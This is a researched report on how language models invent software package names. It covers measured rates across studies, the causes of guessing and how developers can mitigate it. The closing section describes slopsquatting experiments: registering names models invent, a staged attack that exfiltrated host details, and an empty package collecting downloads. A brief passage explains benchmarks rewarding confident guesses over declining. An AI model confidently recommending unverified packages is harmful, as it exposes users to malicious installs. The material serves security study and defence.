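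Somebody has to add rules files to each project and keep them up to date. Schmid and McDonald warn that old skill files left on users' computers could eventually do more harm than good. Next.js avoids this problem by including its documentation in the package, so each upgrade replaces the old copy. Since version 16.3, it has also added a notice to the project's AGENTS.md when it detects an agent, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know". Users can turn this off, but if they only delete the notice, Next.js writes it again.

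### When documentation makes the answer worse

Extra documentation can also mislead a model about things it already knew. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), using 622 short Python tasks that each required one particular call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each call appeared in a large public collection of code, and treated an answer as valid if the call existed and had acceptable arguments. Without extra documentation, GPT-4o got 94% of the common calls right but only 39% of the rare ones, which appeared ten times or fewer.

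The researchers then searched the documentation using the model's first attempt, added one result to the prompt and had the model try again. They set the search to find the right page only half the time.

| GPT-4o, valid calls | Common calls | Rare calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always added | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Added only when needed | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

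Even an unreliable search helped with rare calls, because the model had little knowledge of them. With common calls, the wrong page often led the model away from a correct answer. To avoid this, the researchers looked up documentation only if the model's first attempt named a call that did not exist, or if the model assigned a probability below 80% to any part of the name (last row). This rule triggered a search for half of the rare calls and 3% of the common ones.

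The damage depends on how often the search finds the right page. In tests with a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, the search had to succeed more than 80% of the time before it stopped making the model worse at common calls. Newer models may also be better at ignoring irrelevant pages, which this 2024 study couldn't test.

Developers can't choose which search tool their users connect, but they control what their documentation pages contain. When StarCoder2-3B always received the right page, including only the call's name raised its share of valid answers from 42% to 53%. A list of the required and optional arguments raised it to 87% and took an average of 53 tokens. The full documentation was about 13 times as long and added only two more points. For developers with little time, an accurate list of calls and their arguments is the best thing to write first.

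### Correcting the mistake when it happens

An error message reaches every agent that runs the faulty code, including those that never opened the documentation. Most messages report only that a name does not exist. Since version 3.10, Python has also suggested similarly spelled names, which helps with typos but rarely with a guess that uses a different word. Developers can write a more helpful message for each common guess, as the scikit-learn team did for `sklearn`. Instant, for example, could have added an error message for `tx.create` explaining that `tx.update` also adds new records.

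Some Next.js error messages list several possible fixes, each with a short label, and link to a page written for agents that explains the drawbacks of each fix.

There is good evidence that models use error messages in general. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming (2026)*, access to a compiler, which translates code and reports faults in it, raised the share of programs that compiled by 5 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. The experiment did not compare different wordings of the error messages. The belief that agents recover faster when the message names the correct call is based on developers' experience.

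Error messages also help only when a request fails. If ChatGPT's phone script worked like the one in the tutorials, it sent OpenCage the name of a country, which is a valid request. OpenCage couldn't have told it apart from any other request and would have returned the correct coordinates. The company had a better chance to step in on its sign-up form, where it could have shown a warning to anyone who answered "ChatGPT".

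Models also invent pages on real websites, such as a documentation page at a plausible address. Only the site's owner can create a page at such an address, whereas anyone can register an invented domain. The owner can search the server's logs for missing pages that many visitors request, and redirect each address to the page that answers the visitor's question. This helps people and agents immediately, although the model will keep producing the wrong address. The case for redirects is based on ordinary web practice, not on tests of how agents respond to them.

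Sending every unknown address to the home page would be a mistake, because the agent would receive a page with no sign that anything was wrong. Many sites already do something similar. When Common Crawl requested llms.txt files, 40% of the responses that reported success contained an ordinary web page instead. If no page matches the invented address, a "not found" error with a link to the index is more useful. If many people look for something the company will never offer, the company can publish a page saying so. OpenCage wrote its 2023 post partly to have somewhere to send users who asked why the phone lookup didn't work.

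## How often do models invent package names?

Published rates range from zero to nearly 100%. Hillah and colleagues had six models write 1,134 ordinary Python programs and found no invented packages. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a very small model that invented 99% of the packages in its install commands. The rates vary partly because of the models and partly because researchers set different tasks and count inventions differently.

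### From a prompt to a percentage

To measure the rate, researchers give a model many programming tasks, extract the package names from its answers (which is harder than it sounds) and look up each name in a registry.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, set the pattern for most later work. They collected the most upvoted questions on 240 topics from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and used a model to write more tasks from the descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the models' answers contained an install command, which gives a package's exact name. Import statements were not a reliable substitute, because a package can have a different name in code. For example, scikit-learn is imported as `sklearn`.

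For every answer, they therefore also asked the model which packages the code needed and, in a second question, which packages the original task would need. They compared the replies with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm from 10 January 2024, and counted any name missing from the lists as invented.

This imitates a user who gets an error and asks the assistant what to install. It also gives the model extra chances to invent a name. But if an attacker had already registered an invented name by January 2024, the name counted as real.

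### Counting names or counting answers

Suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts. Half of its answers need no packages, and the other half name 1,000 packages in total. The model invented 50 of these names, which appear across 30 answers.

The mention-level rate is the share of package references that are invented, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

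Now suppose that another model makes mistakes just as often but declines 300 of the prompts, spread evenly over easy and hard ones.

| | Answers every prompt | Declines 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Package references | 1,000 | 700 |
| Invented names | 50 | 35 |
| Answers with an invented name | 30 | 21 |
| Mention-level rate | 5% | 5% |
| Generation-level rate | 3% | 2.1% |

The model that declines looks safer by the generation-level rate, but anyone who gets an answer from it runs the same risk as before.

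A different weakness of the mention-level rate is that a few very long lists of packages can dominate it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen model invented 47.9% of all the packages it named. The average of the rates for each prompt was 30.0%, because the model's longest lists also had the highest shares of invented packages.

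### The 2024 baseline

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 of those cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. These cases included 205,474 distinct invented names.

The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.59%, and a small DeepSeek model had the lowest rate among the open models, 13.63%. The models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%).

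Few people still use these models, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison, and even there they have some problems. The researchers ran the open models in a compressed form that needs less memory. They expected this to make little difference, but later tests of small models suggest that compression can greatly raise the rate of invented names, so it may explain part of the gap between open and commercial models.

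Djire and colleagues also argue that earlier tests counted modules from Python's standard library as inventions. These modules are real, but they aren't on PyPI because they come with the language. In their own test, this mistake would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. It's unclear how much it affected the 2024 figures.

Bar Lanyado, the researcher who registered huggingface-cli, measured rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4 in an even earlier test. Spracklen and colleagues got 5.76% and 4.05% for the same two models. A difference that large is a good reason not to compare rates from different studies directly.

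### Five models in April 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in earlier versions.

| Model | Invented, share of mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name | Prompts without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
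| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

About one in 30 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained an invented name, compared with one in 47 from GPT-5.4-mini. The GPT model has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. About 3.1% of its usable answers had an invented name, ranking it third by that measure. Churilov also set it to do as little reasoning as possible to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

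DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, did about as well as the commercial ones. The large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed for at least one leading open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than Sonnet, the larger and more expensive of the two Claude models, so size did not determine the ranking. Churilov has no explanation for this.

All five rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the commercial average of 5.2% from 2024. Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as good as the best commercial ones were then. Churilov used the same prompts but extracted package names differently, taking them from the install commands and import statements in each answer and asking the models no further questions. The published rates imply about 0.7 package references per answer, compared with nearly four for Spracklen and colleagues.

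Asking a model for a list of packages probably leads it to guess more, which would make the 2024 models look worse. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make those models look better. Both problems would make models seem to have improved more than they did. But errors in Churilov's method raise the newer models' rates, so it's hard to tell whether models improved in those two years.

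### Correct code that counted as a mistake

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. Version 4 lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and its largest correction was for correct code that had been miscounted as errors.

The earlier versions looked up import names in a list of PyPI packages and counted any missing name as invented, even when it belonged to a real package with a different name. Version 4 uses a table of about 1,157 import names to find the package each one belongs to, and counts the import as correct if that package exists.

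The one exception is an import name that a model wrote in an install command at least once. Churilov still treats it as a possible invention, because it is the wrong name to use in that command.

Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages, and 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old list. Another 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a package name, for example because they contained a space. The remaining 12 were one spelling variant and 11 names whose status Churilov could not establish.

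Version 4 also replaced the old list with live lookups. Churilov checked each name in two ways on 7 November and again the next day, and counted it as missing only if all four checks agreed. If a package did exist, its creation date showed whether somebody had registered it before or after the model wrote the name. Only a later registration counts as an invention. (About 1% of the invented names had gained a package in the six months since April.)

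*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) shows how much errors in an early version of a checking tool can inflate the measured rate of invented packages. Raj and Sahu built a tool that checks the packages in code written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a personal computer. At first the tool rejected the model's final attempt in 79% of runs. It was mistaking ordinary English words in the explanations around the code for package names, and in one case it reported "and" as an invented package. The share fell to 57% after they limited the search to code, and to about 29% after they added a table of import names. The prompt sets overlapped but weren't identical, so these fixes may not explain the whole drop.

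Even the 29% is not a rate of invented names, because half of the tool's warnings were for packages that exist on PyPI but looked suspicious, such as those with no link to a code repository.

### Why Python is now worse than JavaScript

In 2024 models invented more JavaScript packages than Python ones. But in Churilov's test, the share of package mentions that were invented was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher for Python than for JavaScript in all five models. The gap is larger when counted by answer. An invented name appeared in 3.9% to 5.9% of the Python answers but only 0.6% to 1.1% of the JavaScript ones, partly because the JavaScript answers named about half as many packages.

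Churilov suggests that Python package names are harder to guess because they mix hyphens, underscores and single words, and often differ from the import name. This is plausible, but some of the gap may be a counting error. The table of import names covers only common packages, so a correct import of a rare package can count as an invention. JavaScript code normally imports a package under its own name, so the error affects only Python.

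The ranking of languages may also depend on the models and the method. Djire and colleagues tested eight small models, which invented an average of 22% of Python packages and 23% of JavaScript packages.

### How much depends on the prompt

Together, Churilov's five models invented 2.3% of the packages they named in answer to older Stack Overflow questions, and 3.1% for questions from 2023. The rates were higher for tasks that a model had written from package descriptions, at 4.8% for older packages and 5.4% for those popular in 2023. GPT-5.4-mini's rate ranged from 1.5% to 6.3% across the four sets. Stack Overflow questions may lead to fewer invented names because they are often about well-known tools that appear often in training data, while a task based on one package's description may call for a package that the model barely knows.

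Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in both Churilov's test and the one by Hillah and colleagues, which makes the effect of the prompts easier to see. In Churilov's test, 5.1% of its Python answers contained an invented name. At that rate, the 189 ordinary programs it wrote for Hillah and colleagues should have contained about ten. They contained none. These tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming exercises built around mainstream libraries, so the model rarely had to guess which package to use. (Hillah and colleagues also looked only at import statements, which may have hidden some mistakes.)

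A further 100 prompts asked for code using obscure or non-existent libraries. This time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used non-existent packages in 24 of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 51. In many of these cases, the prompt supplied the false name and the model used it. Accepting a false name is a weakness, since people do misremember names, but it is different from inventing one.

Raj and Sahu similarly found that their tool rejected 73% of Llama's final attempts on the prompts most strongly designed to provoke an invention, but none of its final attempts at data-engineering tasks.

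An average rate is a poor guide to a particular developer's risk. A developer doing routine data analysis with well-known libraries may almost never see an invented package, while one who asks for the newest tool in a small field should expect to see them regularly.

### Rust and the problem of size

Packages for the programming language Rust are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, had six models write code for 2,794 tasks and found that 22.2% of 48,494 references were to crates that don't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.2%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.9%.

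This rate can't be compared directly with Churilov's much lower ones because the two tests count different things. Nearly half of the crates counted as invented were real parts of Rust's standard library or of other crates, which the model had used without writing their full names. Such code will not compile, but the model has not made up a package. Without these cases the rate would be roughly 12%. Some of the remaining cases may be extraction errors. Five of the ten most common invented names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which looks like a tab character that the software misread.

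The security risk is also lower than the percentage suggests, because Rust downloads a crate only if the project's configuration file lists it. A wrong name that appears only in the code installs nothing.

Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from larger models. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the rate stayed between 18.8% and 21.6%. Djire and colleagues, however, found a large benefit from larger models in all three families where they tested two sizes.

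| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 39.2% (1.3 billion) | 20.9% (6.7 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 38.2% (1 billion) | 18.4% (4 billion) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47.9% (1.5 billion) | 27.6% (3 billion) |

The most likely explanation is that the models were given different tasks. Djire and colleagues asked for a list of useful packages in Python, JavaScript, Ruby or Rust, and a larger model can memorise more package names. Zheng and colleagues asked for code, and many of the mistakes they counted came from confusion about how Rust organises its names, which memorising more names may not fix.

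Across model families, a larger model doesn't always invent fewer packages either. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was the largest model that Djire and colleagues tested, and it invented 29.7% of its packages. Mistral's model, with 7 billion, had the lowest rate, 16.1%. The average over all eight models was 35% for Ruby and 38% for Rust, well above the averages for Python and JavaScript. All eight are small enough to run on modest hardware and much weaker than the models most developers use.

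### Compressed models and install commands

People who run a model on their own computer often compress it by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Haque and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models for shell commands that install Go packages, so any mistake would be in a command that a user or an agent might run.

With 8 bits per parameter, the rate of invented package names changed by less than 2.5 percentage points at every model size but one. With 4 bits, the smallest model's rate rose from 41% to 96% on tasks from Stack Overflow, and from 54% to 99% on a set of short exercises.

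In one exception, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of invented package names on the Stack Overflow tasks fell from 34% to 10% when the model was compressed to 4 bits. It also named fewer than half as many packages as before, so it may have kept to the ones it was most likely to get right.

A Go package's name is usually a web address, often on GitHub. Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its address did not respond, but they acknowledge that Go can sometimes install a package from such an address. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though that uncertainty is unlikely to explain a jump from 41% to 96% in the same model. For anyone running a very small model locally, 8 bits looks much safer than 4.

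### Newer models and agents that can look names up

The companies behind the five models in Churilov's test have all released stronger models since April 2026, but there seems to be no comparable test of the newer models yet. The models in Churilov's test also answered from memory, while many coding agents can now search the web or query a registry before they name a package.

The security company Trend Micro tested coding agents in 2025. In *Slopsquatting*, Park first gave 11 models 100 web-development tasks that asked for the latest Python libraries. Most answers contained no invented packages, but a few tasks that combined several new libraries led to two to four each. Park then ran the ten worst tasks by hand in three coding tools. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented about half as many packages as the plain models. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search,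 invented the fewest, but still some. It sometimes found a real JavaScript package and recommended it for Python without checking that it was on PyPI.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears. Park picked the ten tasks on which the plain models had done worst, and part of a very bad result is usually bad luck. The plain models would probably have produced fewer inventions on a second run too.

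DepScope, which offers a package lookup tool for agents, published a small test in April 2026 using 30 prompts that each contained an invented package name. Without the tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each recommended the false package 12 times. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once and GPT-5.4 never did. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than any in Churilov's test, avoided all 30 without the tool. That result is encouraging, but DepScope was testing its own product, and a model that recommended the false package for one such prompt in 20 would still have about a one in five chance of avoiding all 30.

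## What do invented names show about what a model has learned?

Invented names are a minority of the mistakes that models make in code. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 3,120 programs written by models and found that the most common fault they classed as a hallucination was a conflict with the user's request. Knowledge errors, which include invented packages, were a separate category. But invented names are unusually easy to study, because a name either exists or doesn't, and researchers can compare a wrong name with every real one.

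Most invented names look like something a developer might have chosen, probably because the model uses a learned prior when it lacks the specific fact. This prior is a set of general expectations about names and interfaces, learned from the training data.

### Five ways to get a name wrong

| Type of error | Invented name | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Two real names merged | `@js-bits/coverage-istanbul-loader` | The `@js-bits` scope, and a loader of this name in another scope |
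| Name carried over from another language | `items.push(x)` in Python | `push` in JavaScript; Python lists use `append` |
| Module name used as a package name | `pip install cv2` | `import cv2` is correct, but the package is `opencv-python` |
| Naming convention extended too far | `npm install @ember/service` | A module inside the main package of Ember, a web framework |
| No close relative | `sklearn.pick_best_classifier()` | Nothing similar; the name only describes the task |

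(The Python list and scikit-learn examples are illustrations.)

In Churilov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly overextended a naming convention when it wrote `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which does not exist. OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software, publishes `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-otlp-http` and `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Anyone who knew only those names would expect the exporter for Jaeger, a tool for viewing traces, to have "trace" in its name too. The model had learned this pattern but missed that the Jaeger package is an exception, named just `@opentelemetry/exporter-jaeger`.

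Spracklen and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance between each of 76,489 distinct invented Python names and the nearest real package name. This distance is the number of single characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Turning `sklearn` into `scikit-learn`, for example, takes five insertions. Only 13.4% of the invented names were one or two edits away, as a typing error would be. Another 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more, including 20.2% at ten or more.

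Spracklen and colleagues think that names ten or more edits apart probably have no common theme. But edit distance compares only spelling. `cv2` is 11 edits from `opencv-python`, although anyone who uses the library would see the connection, and a long name that joins two real ones can be far from both. The figures show that few invented names are misspellings, but not how many are unrelated to any real name.

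Confusion between languages accounts for a smaller share. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% matched real JavaScript packages on npm, and less than 1% matched packages in eight other registries combined. Some of the npm matches are probably coincidences, since npm had 5.1 million packages and PyPI 573,000.

Outdated knowledge explains almost none of the invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues found 12,871 packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared, and the models named only 133 of them.

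### Ten runs of the same prompt

Models often invent the same name again when given the same prompt, which suggests that many invented names are not random slips. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented Python packages and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs, 39% never came back, and 18% came back in some runs.

A name with a 50% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten runs only about 0.1% of the time, so the names that always came back must be ones to which the model assigns a high probability. The rate of invented packages rose slightly when the models could not choose unlikely tokens.

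However, the 43% may be higher than the rate in everyday use because it depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. In the main experiment, the models wrote code at an ordinary temperature of 0.7 but answered the follow-up questions about packages at 0.01, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

If the repetition test used the same settings, a name invented in the reply about the original task would almost always recur, while one invented in the reply about the newly written code could disappear whenever the code changed. This might explain part of the split between names that always recur and names that never do.

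### Where models agree

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. This suggests that each model makes its own mistakes, but Churilov's 2026 results show much more agreement between models.

Churilov compared the models' lists of invented names using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number of different names across the two. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 different names, 344 of which were on both lists, giving a similarity of 0.342. If the two lists were equally long, each would have about 675 names, and about half of those would also be on the other list.

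This was the highest similarity of any pair. The mean was 0.219. For two lists of equal length, that means about 36% of each model's inventions also appear on the other's list.

Of the 2,282 distinct names in the test, 104 were universal names, meaning that all five models invented them. If each model had instead drawn 30% of the 2,282 names at random, only five or six would have ended up on all five lists. (Claude Haiku 4.5's list contained 27% of them.)

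The universal names make up less than 5% of the distinct names but 42% of the times the models wrote an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). The 81% figure counts distinct names, so a name that one model wrote once has the same weight as a name that five models wrote dozens of times. The models often share their common mistakes, and the differences between them are mainly in the rare ones.

Fifty-four of the universal names are one edit away from a registered package. They could be near misses, but some may match by chance. PyPI now has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so almost any short string is close to one of them. Churilov dropped a two-edit limit because it matched 81 of the 104 names. To tell how many of the 54 are real near misses, someone would have to run the same check on random names of the same length.

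### Shared text or shared conventions?

Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models invent the same name, but says the data cannot distinguish between them. The first is that AI companies collect much of the same public text, so every model can learn the same wrong name from a tutorial that calls a package by its module name or a nickname. The second is that each model separately learns the same naming conventions, then applies them to the same case where they don't hold. Shared text can only explain a wrong name that already appears on the web, whereas shared conventions could lead models to a name that nobody has ever written.

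`cv2` fits the first explanation because a huge amount of public code contains `import cv2`. The Jaeger exporter fits the second, although a programmer may have made the same mistake online before the model did.

The Ember names are harder to interpret. `import Service from '@ember/service'` is correct Ember code, and the only mistake is trying to install the module as a separate package. Churilov excluded correct imports for Python but not for JavaScript. Four Ember names account for 148 of the 209 mentions of universal npm names, and some of those 148 may come from correct code.

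Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company and presumably share a lot of training text, yet their similarity is only 0.176, almost the lowest of any pair. This suggests that text only one company has collected has little effect, though text that every company has collected could still have a large one.

The models may also agree because all five received the same prompts. One model-written prompt is for a rate limiter for the web framework Flask, and it appears to shorten the library's real name, Flask-Limiter. Models that copy a wrong name from the same prompt will agree even if they have learned nothing in common.

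The Rust study by Zheng and colleagues seems to support the explanation that models invent similar names because they learned from the same text. The average similarity between models was 0.44 when they treated a module as a separate crate, compared with 0.16 for other invented crates. Module names are real and appear throughout Rust code, so every model will have seen them.

But the study may have counted some correct code as errors. A Rust program that has already imported a module from the standard library can refer to it by its short name, and the researchers' software could misread that name as a reference to a crate. Models that had written the same correct code would then appear to share an error.

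Other patterns in the study have a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues report that 86% of the remaining mentions were within five edits of a real crate, and that 33% lacked a hyphen that the real name has. They think models tend to leave hyphens out, but their four examples are all names of types in Rust libraries, which programmers correctly write as one word. The study also found that 39% of the most frequent invented crates had names from other languages or operating systems. This is better evidence of carry-over, though names can resemble each other by accident.

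Researchers could get better evidence from one of the few models with public training data, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. They could collect the names that the model invents and search the data for each one. If most of the names were missing, the model could not have copied them.

To test directly whether models rely on naming conventions, researchers could describe a fictional family of packages with a regular naming pattern and ask several models to name a member that the description leaves out. No training text would contain the family, so if the models agreed on a name, they would have to be relying on conventions. Each explanation is probably true for some names, and these tests would show which is more common.

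### Why a model guesses at all

None of this explains why a model writes a doubtful name instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues begin with what looks like an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose that half the statements in a test are true and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

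error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors, so V/E is small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from reality around the threshold, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. When both terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements will make errors in roughly 20% or more of what it writes.

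Judging is hardest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For these, the paper builds on an idea of Alan Turing's to derive a bound from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all.

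With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. Take 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them seen once, with 364 wrong dates for each person. The bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, minus δ. A simpler version of the argument appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't allow for prompts or for a model that answers "I don't know".

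The bound doesn't give a rate for package names, because it assumes that each correct answer is random. Package names partly follow patterns, so a model can sometimes get one right without having seen it. The patterns also make its wrong guesses more alike. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, but many invented package names recur every time the question is repeated. A project's other packages make some names much more likely than others, while there is little to make a model favor one date over another.

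The bound also applies only to the first stage of training. Later training could teach a model to decline, but most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. A program with an invented package fails such a test, but an empty answer fails too, so even a guess with a 5% chance of success raises the model's expected score.

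Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and declining would score zero. At 80% confidence, answering would score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should decline. At 95%, the average would be +0.5, so it should answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the scoring systems used in training may favour long, confident answers, which would further encourage guessing. These arguments about incentives don't show how many invented packages would disappear if the scoring changed.

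### Whether the model registers the gap

Models can often recognise that names they invented are not real. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time, including on names they had invented. CodeLlama accepted most names as valid. The test was probably easier than it sounds, because the real names came from the models' own answers and many would have been well-known packages. Still, three of the models had some information that could have prevented the error.

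Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, help predict whether its answer will be correct.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's small Gemma 2 models on the names of films, cities, songs and athletes, and found separate signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal could make a model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "familiar" one could make it invent facts about people who don't exist.

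In 2025 Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it has since replaced. The model declined to answer by default, but a familiar name suppressed this response. Sometimes the model then answered wrongly because it lacked the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, it named one he hadn't written.

Invented packages might arise in the same way. Every part of `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` is familiar, which could suppress the model's uncertainty even though the whole name is new. None of these experiments used package names, so this is only a hypothesis.

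### Common, wanted or well designed

If models write `tx.create`, the safest conclusion for a developer is that similar methods are common in the training data, because this follows most directly from how models learn. Concluding that users want the method, or that it would be good design, requires separate evidence.

| Invention | Common in existing text? | Do users want it? | Would it be good design? |
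|---|---|---|---|
| `cv2` as a package to install | Yes, in import statements | They want OpenCV under any name | Unclear, since four packages provide `cv2` |
| Phone location through OpenCage | Yes, in video tutorials | Yes | No, because it can't work |
| `push` on a Python list | Yes, in JavaScript | Perhaps some newcomers | Probably not, since `append` does the same |

Each of these questions needs a different test. A search of public code shows how common a name is. A developer can judge a design by giving beginners the new name and checking whether they make fewer mistakes and whether the method does what they expect.

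Demand is harder to measure. According to Andrew Nesbitt's *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), registries' logs of failed requests could show which missing packages developers try to install. Those logs would be better evidence of demand than a model's output, because they record what people and their agents did. But they would mix people who thought of a name themselves with people who got it from a model. Logs from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would help separate the two, since few people were getting package names from models then.

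The invented Jaeger exporter is reasonable evidence of a naming problem, because the real names were inconsistent and a newcomer could easily make the same guess. But it isn't evidence of demand for such an exporter. OpenTelemetry has deprecated its Jaeger exporters because Jaeger can now receive data in OpenTelemetry's own format.

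## Who registers invented package names, and what has come of it?

Researchers were registering invented package names before anyone had documented an attacker doing it. In 2023 Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, put popular questions from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT and looked up the packages in its answers. As Lanyado (2023) reported in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, led to at least one package that nobody had published. For Python it was more than 80 of 227. (Lanyado also asked for further packages after each answer, which probably raised both numbers.)

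Lanyado's team then staged an attack. They took an npm package name that ChatGPT had invented in one conversation, published a package under it, and started a second conversation posing as an unsuspecting developer. ChatGPT recommended the same name, and installing the package sent the computer's name and a folder path to the team's server. This showed the attack could work, but the researchers played both the attacker and the victim.

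### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes Lanyado's next experiment, which involved real users. This larger test, from March 2024, used 47,803 questions, five programming languages and four models. The four models had 215 invented packages in common. Many of the invented Go names pointed to GitHub accounts that belonged to someone else, and many of the .NET names began with a prefix that the registry reserves for a company such as Microsoft, so outsiders could not have registered them.

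Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the Python name `huggingface-cli`, which nobody had registered, and counted "more than 30k authentic downloads" in three months. A search of GitHub also found several large companies that used or recommended the package. One was Alibaba, whose installation instructions for the research project GraphTranslator included the command to install it, according to a report by The Register in the AI Incident Database.

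However, `huggingface-cli` was already the name of a command that comes with `huggingface_hub`, the Python package for the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone who had seen the command in a tutorial could have typed `pip install huggingface-cli` without using a model. The person who wrote Alibaba's instructions may have copied the line from a chatbot or made the same mistake alone. Since the name kept appearing in models' recommendations, some of the downloads very probably came from them, but the experiment can't show how many.

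Some of the downloads may have been automatic. To measure automatic traffic, Lanyado uploaded a second package with a nonsense name, which only mirrors and security scanners had any reason to download. Lanyado calls the 30,000 downloads authentic but doesn't give the second package's count or explain the adjustment. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and describes their origin as unclear.

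Comparing downloads with those of a nonsense name also can't correct for one machine installing the same package repeatedly. A project that runs automatic tests 20 times a day and reinstalls its packages each time would produce 1,800 downloads in 90 days from a single mistake.

### Commands that nobody had published

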